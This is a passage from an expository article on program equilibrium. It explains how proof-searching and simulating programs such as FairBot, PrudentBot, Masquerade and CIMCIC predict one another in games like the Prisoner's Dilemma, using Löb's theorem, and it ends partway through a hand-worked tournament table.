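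orthonormal's claim uses "un-exploitable" in the other sense, safe against forcing, which means that no opponent can push the program below its equilibrium payoff while gaining by it. This applies to any game that has an equilibrium to compare with.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two properties are the same for programs that make definite moves. X gets less than its equilibrium payoff of 1 only when it cooperates with a defector, and the defector then gets 3 instead of 1. So any opponent that forces X below its equilibrium payoff also gains by doing so.

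Random moves separate the two. Consider a program that cooperates with probability 0.9 if it can prove that its opponent independently does the same, and defects otherwise. In a match where both programs cooperate nine times in ten, each averages

0.81 × 2 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.9

The program cooperates while its opponent defects in 9% of rounds, but its average payoff is still well above 1. It defects against every other opponent and gets at least 1, so no opponent can force its average below 1.

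A program can also be unexploitable in the first sense but not the second. The CDT program is never suckered, because it never cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the game with L and R shows that it is not safe against forcing. A proof that a program is never suckered is therefore no evidence about how it would do in Chicken.

orthonormal's wording in the comments on *Decision Theories, Part 3.5* is stricter than safety against forcing, because it requires the agent to gain whenever its opponent does. The less strict version of the insisting program doesn't satisfy it in the coordination game where matching on *b* pays X 1 and Y 2. Y gains a point by always choosing *b*, while X gets only what its default equilibrium would have paid. The original version does satisfy it, since it leaves its default only for a higher payoff, but in that game it gets 0 against a Y that always chooses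 *b*, when it could have had 1.

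## When both programs try to predict each other

A CDT program chooses its move by deducing its opponent's move, so when two of them meet, each has to reason about a program that is reasoning about it. In zero-sum games, each program averages at least the value of the game, so in Rock, Paper, Scissors both average exactly 0. In other games, the outcome depends on how the programs predict each other.

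Plain simulation fails because each program would keep running the other for ever. Proofs can avoid this problem, even though it seems that X can't choose until it knows Y's move and Y can't choose until it knows X's. A FairBot, for example, is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates. When two FairBots play each other, both proof searches succeed, so both programs cooperate. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this case. None at first gave the right answer for a valid reason. They usually guessed that both searches would run out and both programs would defect.

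### The Löbian circle

Let S and T be two statements, and suppose that a formal system such as Peano arithmetic proves both of these:

- If S is provable, then T is true.
- If T is provable, then S is true.

The system then proves S and T outright. Barasz and colleagues call this arrangement a Löbian circle, and their proof takes only a few lines:

1. Suppose "S and T" is provable.
2. Then S is provable and T is provable, since each is half of what the system has proved.
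3. T is true because S is provable, and S is true because T is provable. So "S and T" is true.
4. Lines 1 to 3 prove "if 'S and T' is provable, then it is true". By Löb's theorem, "S and T" is provable.

With □ meaning "is provable", the two assumptions are □S → T and □T → S. Together they imply □(S ∧ T) → (S ∧ T), and S ∧ T then follows by Löb's theorem.

### How search order picks the equilibrium

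Take a game in which both players want to match and both prefer to match on A:

| | Y plays A | Y plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **X plays A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **X plays B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

X and Y are both CDT programs, and each first looks for a proof that the other plays A. Let S be "X plays A" and T be "Y plays A". If T is provable, X finds the proof and plays its best reply, which is A, so S is true. If S is provable, T is true for the same reason. By Löb's theorem, both statements are therefore provable, so both searches succeed and each program gets 2.

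Now suppose that each program first looks for a proof that the other plays B. The best reply to B is B, which gives 1 instead of 0, so by the same argument both play B and get 1 each, even if their default is A. The argument does not depend on which match has the higher payoff.

In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, from 2026, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld makes the same point about FairBots. If you rename their actions "A" and "B", they both output whichever label they look for a proof of, even if that label means defection. The host, Daniel Filan, compares this to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy. The naive program also made a self-fulfilling prediction, but it was wrong about its own payoffs as a result. Here X is right about both Y's move and its own best reply, and the only problem is that the two programs may have settled on the worse equilibrium.

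The argument assumes that each program acts as soon as it finds a proof about the first move on its list, and that the formal system can verify this from the program's code. It also assumes that the module searches all proofs, including strange ones that use Löb's theorem, and searches far enough to find the one it needs. Barasz and colleagues note that the two programs can use different formal systems, as long as both systems prove everything that a common core proves and the core can verify this.

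The search order determines which circular argument works. Suppose both programs first look for a proof that the other plays A. Then a proof that Y plays B makes X play B only if there is no proof that Y plays A. A consistent proof system never proves both, but it can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that X plays B if Y provably plays B, which the circular argument for B requires. If the programs instead searched all proofs in order of length, neither this implication nor the corresponding one for A would follow directly from the code, so that case would need its own analysis.

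### Opposite search orders

Suppose X looks first for a proof that Y plays A, while Y looks first for a proof that X plays B. Then a circular argument, in which each program's choice implies the other's, can't prove that both play A or that both play B. In the case of A, a proof that X plays A would make Y play A only if Y's first search had failed, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that a search of its own proofs fails.

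X's first search therefore finds nothing. A proof that Y plays A would imply that Y's own first search fails, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof. Y's first search fails for the same reason. A longer calculation in provability logic shows that the second searches fail too, whatever the defaults are. Both programs then play their defaults. These match if the programmers happened to choose the same equilibrium; otherwise each program gets 0.

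A stronger module can break this deadlock. Let X's module use Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, while Y's module uses Peano arithmetic alone:

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "X plays A".
2. X's module can prove that this proof exists. By its extra axiom, it can also prove that Y finds no proof that X plays B.
3. X's module therefore proves that Y plays A, and X plays A.
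4. Peano arithmetic can carry out lines 1 to 3, so by Löb's theorem it proves "X plays A". Y finds this proof and plays A as well.

The programs follow the search order of the one with the stronger module. Here that benefits both, but in the Battle of the Sexes it would let the stronger program get its preferred match.

### Self-play in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Whenever two CDT programs both succeed in deducing each other's moves, including through a Löbian circle, each move is a best reply to the other, so the two moves form a Nash equilibrium.

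In Chicken, the two moves in such a circle are different. If X looks first for a proof that Y swerves, and Y looks first for a proof that X drives straight, the circle makes X drive straight and get 3 while Y swerves and gets 1. Two copies whose code treats both roles alike can't reach this outcome. The module proves the same things about both copies, so if both deductions succeeded, both drivers would make the same move, and neither would be playing a best reply. Both deductions therefore fail, and the copies play their default. They crash and get 0 each if the default is to drive straight, and average 1.5 if it is the mixed equilibrium.

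In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is dominant, so two CDT programs both defect and get 1 each, whatever their search orders and proof lengths.

Two FairBots cooperate because each responds to a proof of the other's cooperation by cooperating. Critch imagines them running on computers in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. Neither answer can affect the other, so from a causal point of view each FairBot would do better to print D. Critch replies that no program can ever defect against a FairBot that cooperates, because a FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. The CDT program makes the causal comparison anyway. It responds to a proof that Y cooperates by defecting, so the circular reasoning that leads FairBots to cooperate fails for it.

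### Searches of limited length

A real module has to give up at some point, so the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem that tracks proof length. Critch proved one. Write □ₖS for "S has a proof of at most k characters". Critch counts characters because a proof with three lines might still be too long to store on any computer. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If the system proves

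for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

then there is a threshold beyond which it proves p(k) for every k.

How fast f has to grow depends on two things that lengthen the proofs. A proof about a particular k has to include the digits of k, which take up about log k characters. The argument also uses proofs that other proofs exist, and these may be longer than the proofs they describe. Critch expects a practical theorem prover could keep their length roughly proportional to that of the original proofs. In that case, any f that grows faster than log k is enough.

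To apply this to the coordination game, let p(k) be the statement that two CDT programs X and Y, which look for A first and search proofs of up to k characters, both play A. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 characters. Extending it to a proof that Y plays A takes only a few more characters, so for large k, X finds this proof within its limit and plays A. Y does the same, so p(k) is true. Since k/2 grows faster than log k, the theorem applies, and both programs play A for every k above some threshold.

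Below the threshold, the searches may fail, and both programs then use their default. If they look for A first and default to B, longer searches raise their payoff from 1 to 2. If they look for B first and default to A, longer searches lower it from 2 to 1.

Critch also proved that two different programs with different limits will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if both limits are large enough. Each program must also search somewhat further when its opponent's code is longer. The proof doesn't depend on the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so "plays A" can replace "cooperates" throughout, and the result covers CDT programs that look for A first.

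The theorem shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its size. A module that tries every text of up to k characters also needs time that grows exponentially with k.

### Simulation that stops at random

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a way to make mutual simulation stop. Each time the program runs, it has a small probability ε of outputting a fixed move without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with its own code as input and responds to the resulting move. The chain of simulations ends with probability ε at each step, so it eventually ends with probability 1. If ε is 1%, the chain takes 100 runs on average. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) points out that only one of the two programs needs this rule.

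Oesterheld's main example program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the resulting move. Two such programs always cooperate with each other. A program that always defects gets an average of 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε points against one of them, which is no more than the 2 points from mutual cooperation if ε is at most one half.

A causal version would play the best reply to the simulated move instead of copying it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it would defect whenever it ran a simulation, so ending the regress does not by itself produce cooperation. In the coordination game the fixed move does the job that search order did for proofs. If both programs have A as their fixed move, every chain ends in A, the best reply to A is A, and both get 2. If both have B, they get 1. If X has A and Y has B, the probabilities p and q that X and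 Y play A satisfy

p = ε + (1 − ε)q and q = (1 − ε)p

For small ε, both are close to one half. The programs draw their random numbers separately, so they match only about half the time, and each averages about 0.75.

This method can be used even when the opponent's code is too complex for proofs, as long as the opponent stops when X runs it. But X learns less than it would from a proof, because it sees only one move when Y may have several it could make. In an earlier example from the Battle of the Sexes, Y chose *a* with probability 0.4 and *b* with probability 0.6, and X's best reply was always *a*, with an average payoff of 0.8. A program that replies to a single simulated move would choose *b* about 60% of the time and average about 0.68.

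Running Y several times would give X a better estimate, but then the simulations may never end, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If each run starts two more with probability 1 − ε, it produces 2 − 2ε new runs on average. This is more than one whenever ε is below one half, so the number of runs tends to grow.

They solve this by choosing the depth in advance. The program reads through a list of random numbers until it reaches one below ε, and the number of entries before that one is its depth. At depth 0 it outputs its opening move. Otherwise, it runs the other programs on the same list with some entries removed from the start, which puts them at smaller depths. The programs can then run any number of simulations, because no chain of simulations is longer than the original depth.

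For this to work, programs must take their random numbers as an input that another program can supply. Cooper and colleagues get their strongest results when all the programs also share one list of random numbers. Sharing a list can hurt a simple best-replier. Suppose X opens with A, Y opens with B, and each replies only to the other's move one step earlier. If they share a list, they play A and B at depth 0, B and A at depth 1, and so on. They never match, so they get 0 instead of about 0.75.

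The two programs can use different methods of prediction. Suppose X looks first for a proof that Y plays A, and Y plays A with probability ε and otherwise copies X. If "Y plays A" is provable, X plays A, so Y plays A whether or not it copies X. By Löb's theorem, "Y plays A" is therefore provable, and both programs play A. Oesterheld uses this argument to show that his program cooperates with FairBot.

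### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues took a more idealised approach, in which an oracle makes the predictions. An oracle that only solves the halting problem can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that consult the same oracle. A reflective oracle can predict these too, because it sometimes answers at random.

The oracle takes a program M and a probability p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. Its answer is always correct unless M's probability of outputting 1 is exactly p, in which case it may answer yes or no with any probability. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with a probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. Always answering yes or always answering no would be wrong, but if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so both answers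 are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to show that some oracle gives consistent answers to all such questions at once.

Their causal agent uses substitution, like the CDT program. With two possible actions, 0 and 1, it replaces its own output in a model of the world with each action in turn, and leaves the other agents running. If u₀ and u₁ are the resulting utilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it describes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

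(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

It then queries the oracle on whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, which is true exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent makes only this one query and acts on the answer, so it always stops.

In the coordination game, let action 1 be A, halve the payoffs, and let q be the probability that Y plays A. Then A is worth q to X and B is worth (1 − q)/2, so E outputs 1 with probability (1 + 3q)/4. X plays A if q is above one third and B if it is below. If q is exactly one third, X may play either. Y reasons in the same way about X, so three outcomes are consistent:

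- Both play A, and each gets 2.
- Both play B, and each gets 1.
- Each plays A with probability one third, and each averages two thirds of a point.

These are the game's three Nash equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues prove the general result that agents of this kind play an equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions consistently, and that for every equilibrium there is an oracle that leads to it. So a best-replying program never needs a default, and it can handle opponents that randomise. But all the agents must consult the same oracle, which in effect already determines which equilibrium they play.

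No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, but a program can approximate one, as *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows. The program's successive approximations converge on the right probabilities, though it cannot determine how close they are at any point. The paper also extends the method to repeated games in which players start out uncertain of each other's strategies. Players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximise their expected payoff eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium.

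The forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* points out that reflective oracles lose the agreements that Löb's theorem made possible. In the coordination game, programmers whose programs search for proofs can guarantee 2 points each by having the programs look for A first. A reflective oracle gives no such guarantee, because an oracle that makes both agents play B is as consistent as one that makes both play A. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the choice of oracle makes no difference to causal agents, since the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

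## Programs that substitute something else

Two CDT programs get 1 point each in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each holds the other's move fixed and varies only its own output. In *Decision Theories, Part 3.75*, orthonormal wanted a program that cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against programs that always cooperate or always defect, and never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It had to do this for a general reason, not because its programmer had listed the right exceptions. Attempts to write such a program differ mainly in what they hold fixed.

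### Recognising a copy

Howard's MIRROR, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates only with programs identical to itself. It is the oldest way to get 2 points when playing against a copy. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 and noted that two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium.

CliqueBot only compares texts. It doesn't predict its opponent or compare its own actions, so it doesn't need a rule for what to hold fixed. However, relying on texts alone makes it brittle. The programmer can add a list of other approved texts but, as Barasz and colleagues point out, must then work out in advance which programs deserve cooperation, and CliqueBot can't extend the list.

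A commenter on *Decision Theories* described a looser kind of clique, intended for climate treaties. Each country's program contains an offer, which is a rule giving the largest emissions cut the country will make for each cut by the other. If the two programs are identical apart from their offers, both countries make the largest cuts that the offers jointly allow. For example, if one country offers to match the other's cut up to 10 units and the other offers to match up to 6, both cut 6. If the programs differ anywhere else, neither country cuts anything.

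*Decision Theories* adds CliqueBot's rule to the CDT program. The patched program cooperates if the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and the opponent's code is identical to its own. Otherwise it runs the CDT program. It recognises a Prisoner's Dilemma from the order of the payoffs in the matrix. A further version also cooperates with equivalent programs that have different code.

The patched program gets 2 points against its copy, but orthonormal rejected it as ad hoc. It needs a separate exception to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and neither exception covers games with three players. Its equivalence rule also excludes some possible partners, because two programs that could cooperate with each other may treat a third program differently and so not be equivalent. Outside its exceptions, the patched program still holds the opponent's move fixed, as the CDT program does.

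### Replacing the code that the opponent reads

orthonormal's next attempt changes the substitution itself. The CDT program tries out different outputs while its opponent, Y, keeps receiving the CDT program's real code. The new program, X, also changes the code that Y receives:

```
For every action x:
    let A(x) be the program that always outputs x
    deduce y(x), the move Y makes when it receives the code of A(x)
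    score x with U(x, y(x))
Output the x with the highest score
```

Y's code and the game stay fixed, while X's output and the code that Y reads vary together. The deductions are safe from spurious counterfactuals because "Y defects when it receives the code of a constant defector" is a fact about two programs, and its truth doesn't depend on what X will do.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor can easily analyse a program that always makes the same choice. It fills the opaque box for a program that always takes one box and leaves it empty for a program that always takes both. X therefore assigns $1,000,000 to taking one box and $1,000 to taking both, so it takes one box. If the predictor can also analyse X, X gets the $1,000,000.

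orthonormal called the program Not Quite Timeless Decision Theory because it has serious faults. One is that it defects against itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, X defects against a constant cooperator, since it scores cooperating at 2 and defecting at 3. It also defects against a constant defector, where the scores are 0 and 1. Now let Y be a copy of X. Y defects against both constant programs, so X scores cooperating at 0 and defecting at 1, and defects. Each copy gets 1 point, as two CDT programs would. Replacing X with a constant program removes the very feature that might have persuaded the copy to cooperate.

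X also assumes that Y will treat it like the constant program it imitates. A predictor may be able to analyse the constant programs but not X, which is more complicated. In that case, X takes one box, which is empty, and gets nothing, while the CDT program would have got $1,000. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a rival can be written to exploit this assumption. If Y cooperates only with the constant cooperator, X calculates a payoff of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. It therefore cooperates and gets 0, while Y gets 3.

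To fix this, X tries to prove, before it outputs the winning action, that Y's move against X itself will give X at least the score it calculated. If it can't, it plays its default equilibrium. This check holds X's real code fixed, as the CDT program does. X is never suckered, because cooperation can be the winning action only if its calculated score is 2, and X then needs a proof that Y will cooperate. In Newcomb's problem, X takes one box only if it can prove that the predictor will fill that box.

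The check doesn't help X cooperate with its copy, though. Cooperating still scores 0 against a copy, so X never gets as far as checking whether the copy would cooperate.

### Imitating programs that respond to their opponent

To get past this, orthonormal let X imitate programs that respond to the opponent's move. Let *f* be a rule that assigns one of X's actions to each possible move by Y. The program A(f) tries to deduce the move Y makes against A(f), and then outputs the action that *f* assigns to it. If X has *n* actions and Y has *m*, there are *n*ᵐ such rules. The Prisoner's Dilemma has four:

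- Always cooperate.
- Always defect.
- Do what the opponent does.
- Do the opposite of what the opponent does.

The program that does what its opponent does is essentially FairBot, and the one that does the opposite is AntiFairBot. X works out how each of the four programs would fare against Y and picks the most successful. It then checks that Y will respond to X as it would to the chosen program, and outputs what that program would output.

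In April 2012 orthonormal claimed that this program implements timeless decision theory and cooperates with itself. orthonormal argued that Y, a copy of X, would cooperate with FairBot, and that no imitated program could get more than 2 points from Y. Both copies would therefore choose FairBot and go on to the check. Each check succeeds if the other program provably cooperates, so the two checks form a Löbian circle and both programs cooperate.

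orthonormal compared each imitated program to a deal offered to Y, such as "I will cooperate if I can deduce that you will". The programs can strike this deal without exchanging messages, because each predicts whether the other will accept. But X insists on the deal that is best for itself. If two such programs have different favourites, they reach no deal, even when each would have accepted a compromise.

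### A withdrawn result and its repair

After discussing the algorithm with other researchers that summer, orthonormal withdrew the claim in *Decision Theories, Part 3.5*. That post also renamed the algorithm Masquerade and called the programs it imitates masks.

The flaw shows up when Masquerade plays FairBot. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that Masquerade will choose a mask that cooperates. Such a mask earns 2 points against FairBot, but a mask that defected while FairBot cooperated would earn 3, and Masquerade would choose it instead. No mask can do this, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But FairBot can't prove this about itself, because it can't prove that its own proof system is consistent.

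A FairBot with a stronger proof system than Masquerade's can complete the argument. orthonormal tried giving Masquerade a weak system for comparing masks and a stronger one for the final check. That version cooperates with FairBot but not with a copy of itself, because the weak system can't prove that the copy cooperates with FairBot.

Using fewer masks didn't help either. Masquerade needs at least the constant defector and FairBot, and even the match between those two is a problem, because FairBot's proof system can't prove that FairBot will fail to find a proof that the defector cooperates.

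*Decision Theories, Part 3.75* repairs the algorithm by changing FairBot. It uses a ladder of proof systems. PA is Peano arithmetic, PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. No system on the ladder can prove its own consistency, but each can prove the consistency of those below it. The revised FairBot works its way up from PA to a fixed limit. At each level it does the following:

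1. If it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, it cooperates at once.
2. If it finds a proof that its opponent defects, it defects at once.

If it reaches the limit without finding either proof, it defects. This FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds a simple proof in PA that the opponent defects. It no longer has to wait for a search to fail, and PA+1 can prove what it does. Because each looks for a proof of cooperation first, two FairBots find the Löbian circle that makes them cooperate rather than the matching one for defection.

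The revised Masquerade has only two masks, the constant defector and this FairBot:

```
For each mask:
    search PA, PA+1, PA+2, ... for a proof of what the mask
    and the opponent do against each other
    record both moves and the mask's payoff
Choose the mask with the highest payoff
If that payoff is more than 1, and some level proves that the opponent
makes the recorded move against Masquerade itself:
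    output the mask's move
Otherwise:
    defect
```

These are the scores of the two masks against four opponents:

| Opponent | Constant defector's score | FairBot's score | Masquerade's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cooperator | 3 | 2 | Defect |
| Constant defector | 1 | 1 | Defect |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 | Cooperate |
| Masquerade | 1 | 2 | Cooperate |

In the last two matches, the check again relies on a Löbian circle. The proof goes through in PA+3 against FairBot and, between two copies of Masquerade, in PA+4, which can prove how Masquerade treats both masks.

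The published proof had a gap. Before the revised FairBot reaches PA+3, it has already looked for proofs in PA, PA+1 and PA+2 that Masquerade defects. A reader asked how PA+3 could be sure that FairBot hadn't found one, since PA+3 can't assume its own consistency. Benja Fallenstein filled the gap with an argument that works inside PA+3:

1. Suppose PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates with FairBot, but FairBot defects.
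2. FairBot would have cooperated on reaching PA+3, so it must have stopped earlier, at a proof that Masquerade defects.
3. PA+3 can trust this earlier proof, so Masquerade does defect.
4. Masquerade would have cooperated if PA+3 proved that FairBot cooperates, so PA+3 doesn't prove this. An inconsistent system proves everything, so PA+3 must be consistent.
5. But PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates, by line 1, and that it defects, by line 2. This contradicts line 4.

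orthonormal accepted this argument. With it, the results in the table rest on proof, but only for the Prisoner's Dilemma and for idealised programs that can consult an oracle about what each system proves. orthonormal expected a version with limited proof lengths to work as well, but the post doesn't supply one. It also only outlines how Masquerade might handle other games. The original claim was much broader, since it offered a general decision theory that would work in any game the tournament might include.

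Masquerade varies more than the CDT program does. When it compares masks, it replaces the whole program that Y reads, including how that program responds to Y. Only the final check holds Masquerade's real code fixed.

One reader suggested a much simpler program, called OpportunisticBot. It first searches briefly for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects if it finds one. Otherwise it searches much longer for the same proof, and cooperates if it finds one. If both searches fail, it defects. Against a program that always cooperates, the short search succeeds, so OpportunisticBot defects and scores 3 points. Against its own copy, the short search has to fail, because a proof that the copy cooperates would make OpportunisticBot defect, and the copy, running the same code, would defect too. The longer search is powerful enough to confirm that the short ones failed, so the two programs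 cooperate through a Löbian circle.

OpportunisticBot does poorly against a program that always cooperates but first runs a long, pointless calculation. Only the longer search can find that this opponent cooperates, so OpportunisticBot cooperates and gets 2 points instead of the 3 it would get by defecting. orthonormal objected that OpportunisticBot would have done better by giving up sooner, so having too much computing power can hurt it. Masquerade defects against the same opponent.

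### FairBot and PrudentBot

At a workshop in April 2013, Barasz and colleagues found a simpler solution for the Prisoner's Dilemma. They started from the original FairBot, which searches in PA alone for a proof that its opponent cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that FairBot cooperates with itself. Unlike CliqueBot, it also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. Two versions can cooperate even if their proof systems contradict each other, such as PA with the axiom that PA is consistent and PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent, because the Löbian circle depends only on what the systems have in common.

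FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with constant cooperators and so gets 2 points where it could get 3. PrudentBot avoids this by adding a second condition. Its rule for an opponent X is:

*Cooperate if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that X defects against a constant defector. Otherwise defect.*

The second condition tests whether the opponent's cooperation depends on how others behave. A constant cooperator fails the test because it cooperates even with a constant defector, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3. PrudentBot also defects against a constant defector, which meets the second condition but fails the first.

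FairBot meets both conditions:

1. PA proves that a constant defector defects. If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that the constant defector cooperates, so FairBot defects against it.
2. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can prove line 1. FairBot therefore passes the test.
3. What remains is the first condition. PrudentBot cooperates if FairBot provably cooperates, and FairBot cooperates if PrudentBot provably cooperates. This is a Löbian circle, so both cooperate.

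PrudentBot also cooperates with its own copy. It defects against a constant defector for the same reason FairBot does, and PA+1 can prove this, so the copy passes the test. The same kind of circular argument then leads both to cooperate.

The test has to use PA+1 because PA can't prove that FairBot or PrudentBot defects against a constant defector. To do so, PA would have to prove its own consistency. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against a copy of itself. Barasz and colleagues add that a stronger system, such as PA+2, would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe.

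FairBot checks only what its opponent does against FairBot's real code, not what would happen if FairBot acted differently. PrudentBot also checks what its opponent would do if given the code of a constant defector instead of PrudentBot's. orthonormal's earlier program made the same substitution to estimate the payoff from defecting. PrudentBot doesn't calculate payoffs, so its rule works only for the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the CDT program can play any game whose payoffs it can read.

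PrudentBot can't do without the question about a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove this for modal agents, which are programs whose moves depend only on what is provable about the opponent's moves against them and against simpler modal agents. Suppose a modal agent X considers only the opponent's move against X, and that X and FairBot cooperate with each other:

1. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X cooperates with it. PA can therefore also prove that FairBot cooperates with X.
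2. PA can prove that a constant cooperator cooperates with X.
3. X considers nothing else, so it can't distinguish FairBot from the constant cooperator. It cooperates with both.

The CDT program also responds only to the opponent's move in the actual match. Changing its response to that move could make it cooperate with FairBot, but it would then also cooperate with programs that always cooperate.

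Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against constant cooperators with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold has to decide whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and put the person in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a large outbreak, though it almost certainly won't mutate. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would infect their friends in return. Barasz and colleagues add that it might make sense to negotiate with the virus if it could predict people's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

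### Why no program is best

No program gets the highest possible score against every opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Those other programs can then do better than X against that opponent.

This opponent has to recognise X's text, which modal agents can't do because they respond only to behaviour. But restricting the tournament to modal agents doesn't remove the problem. Barasz and colleagues show that if two modal agents ever behave differently against some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Their example, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with a constant defector. PrudentBot gets 1 point against TrollBot because it sensibly defects against a constant defector.

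Another obstacle is slow opponents such as WaitFairBot, a family of programs that resemble FairBot but use systems higher up the ladder. Only a system higher still can prove that they cooperate. Barasz and colleagues state, without giving the full proof, that any modal agent that defects against a constant defector will fail to reach mutual cooperation with any member of this family that is slow enough. Choosing a higher level for PrudentBot's searches doesn't remove the obstacle, because there is always a slower WaitFairBot.

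orthonormal tried to define a weaker standard that allows for both problems. A program fails it if its programmer would regret not having added a special rule for the current opponent. The standard ignores losses to opponents like TrollBot, which punish a program for how it treats others, and losses that longer searches would prevent. FairBot fails because its programmer would want to add a rule for defecting against the constant cooperator.

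Masquerade fails too, because of an opponent called StupidBot. StupidBot cooperates with any program that PA+4 can prove cooperates with FairBot, without checking how that program treats StupidBot itself. Masquerade cooperates with StupidBot and gets 2 points. With a special rule to defect against StupidBot, it would have earned 3, because it would still have cooperated with FairBot.

Barasz and colleagues describe a similar program, JustBot, which cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can score 3 points against JustBot. No modal agent can do this, because JustBot behaves exactly like FairBot and a modal agent must treat the two alike. Whether JustBot is exploitable therefore depends on which opponents the tournament admits. Barasz and colleagues leave open whether a useful standard of optimality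 exists despite these obstacles.

### Which cooperative programs work together

Since no program is best, programmers may well submit different ones, and it matters whether these cooperate with each other. Oesterheld examined four: FairBot, PrudentBot, his own simulating program, which copies its opponent except when it cooperates at random, and a program called CIMCIC. CIMCIC, which Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell introduced in 2022, cooperates if it can prove this statement:

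*If CIMCIC cooperates, its opponent cooperates.*

This statement would be true of any opponent if CIMCIC defected, so it resembles the kind that misled the naive program. But CIMCIC cooperates whenever it finds the proof, which makes the "if" part true, so a sound proof guarantees that the opponent cooperates too. CIMCIC lets its own output vary, as the CDT program does, but it doesn't hold the opponent's move fixed. Like FairBot, it cooperates with constant cooperators.

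Oesterheld shows that any two of these four programs cooperate with each other, and that every such pair is a program equilibrium. The simplest case is CIMCIC against the simulating program. If CIMCIC cooperates, the simulating program either cooperates at random or copies CIMCIC's cooperation, so CIMCIC can prove its statement without Löb's theorem. CliqueBot is not compatible with any of the four.

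PrudentBot needs a small change before it can cooperate with the simulating program. That program sometimes cooperates at random, even with a constant defector, so it fails PrudentBot's original test. Oesterheld's version requires only that the opponent defect against a constant defector with at least a chosen probability. If the simulating program cooperates at random 1% of the time, both programs cooperate when the threshold is 99%. At 99.5%, PrudentBot defects, and the simulating program cooperates only in the 1% of matches where it doesn't run a simulation.

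## A small tournament worked by hand

We can work out by hand a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament among six of the programs described so far: a constant cooperator, a constant defector, CliqueBot, FairBot, PrudentBot and the CDT program. Each plays one match against every program, including a copy of itself. In a match between copies, only one copy's payoff counts toward the program's total. Proof searches carry no penalty and run as long as they need to, and modules make no errors.

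The table gives the row program's payoff in each match.

| | Cooperator | Defector | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | CDT program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | **4** |
| **Constant defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **8** |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **9** |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | **9** |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | **10** |
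| **CDT program** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **8** |

The moves behind these payoffs are as follows, with C for cooperating and D for defecting.

| Match | Moves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator and itself | C, C | Its move is fixed |
| Cooperator and defector | C, D | Both moves are fixed |
| Cooperator and CliqueBot | C, D | The texts differ |
| Cooperator and FairBot | C, C | FairBot easily proves that its opponent cooperates |
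| Cooperator and PrudentBot | C, D | The cooperator would also cooperate with a defector |
| Cooperator and CDT program | C, D | Defecting on a cooperator pays 3 instead of 2 |
| Defector and itself | D, D | Its move is fixed |
| Defector and CliqueBot | D, D | The texts differ |
| Defector and FairBot or PrudentBot | D, D | There is no proof that the defector cooperates |
| Defector and CDT program | D, D | Defecting is the best reply |
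| CliqueBot and itself | C, C | The texts match |
| CliqueBot and FairBot or PrudentBot | D, D | The texts differ, so there is no proof that CliqueBot cooperates |
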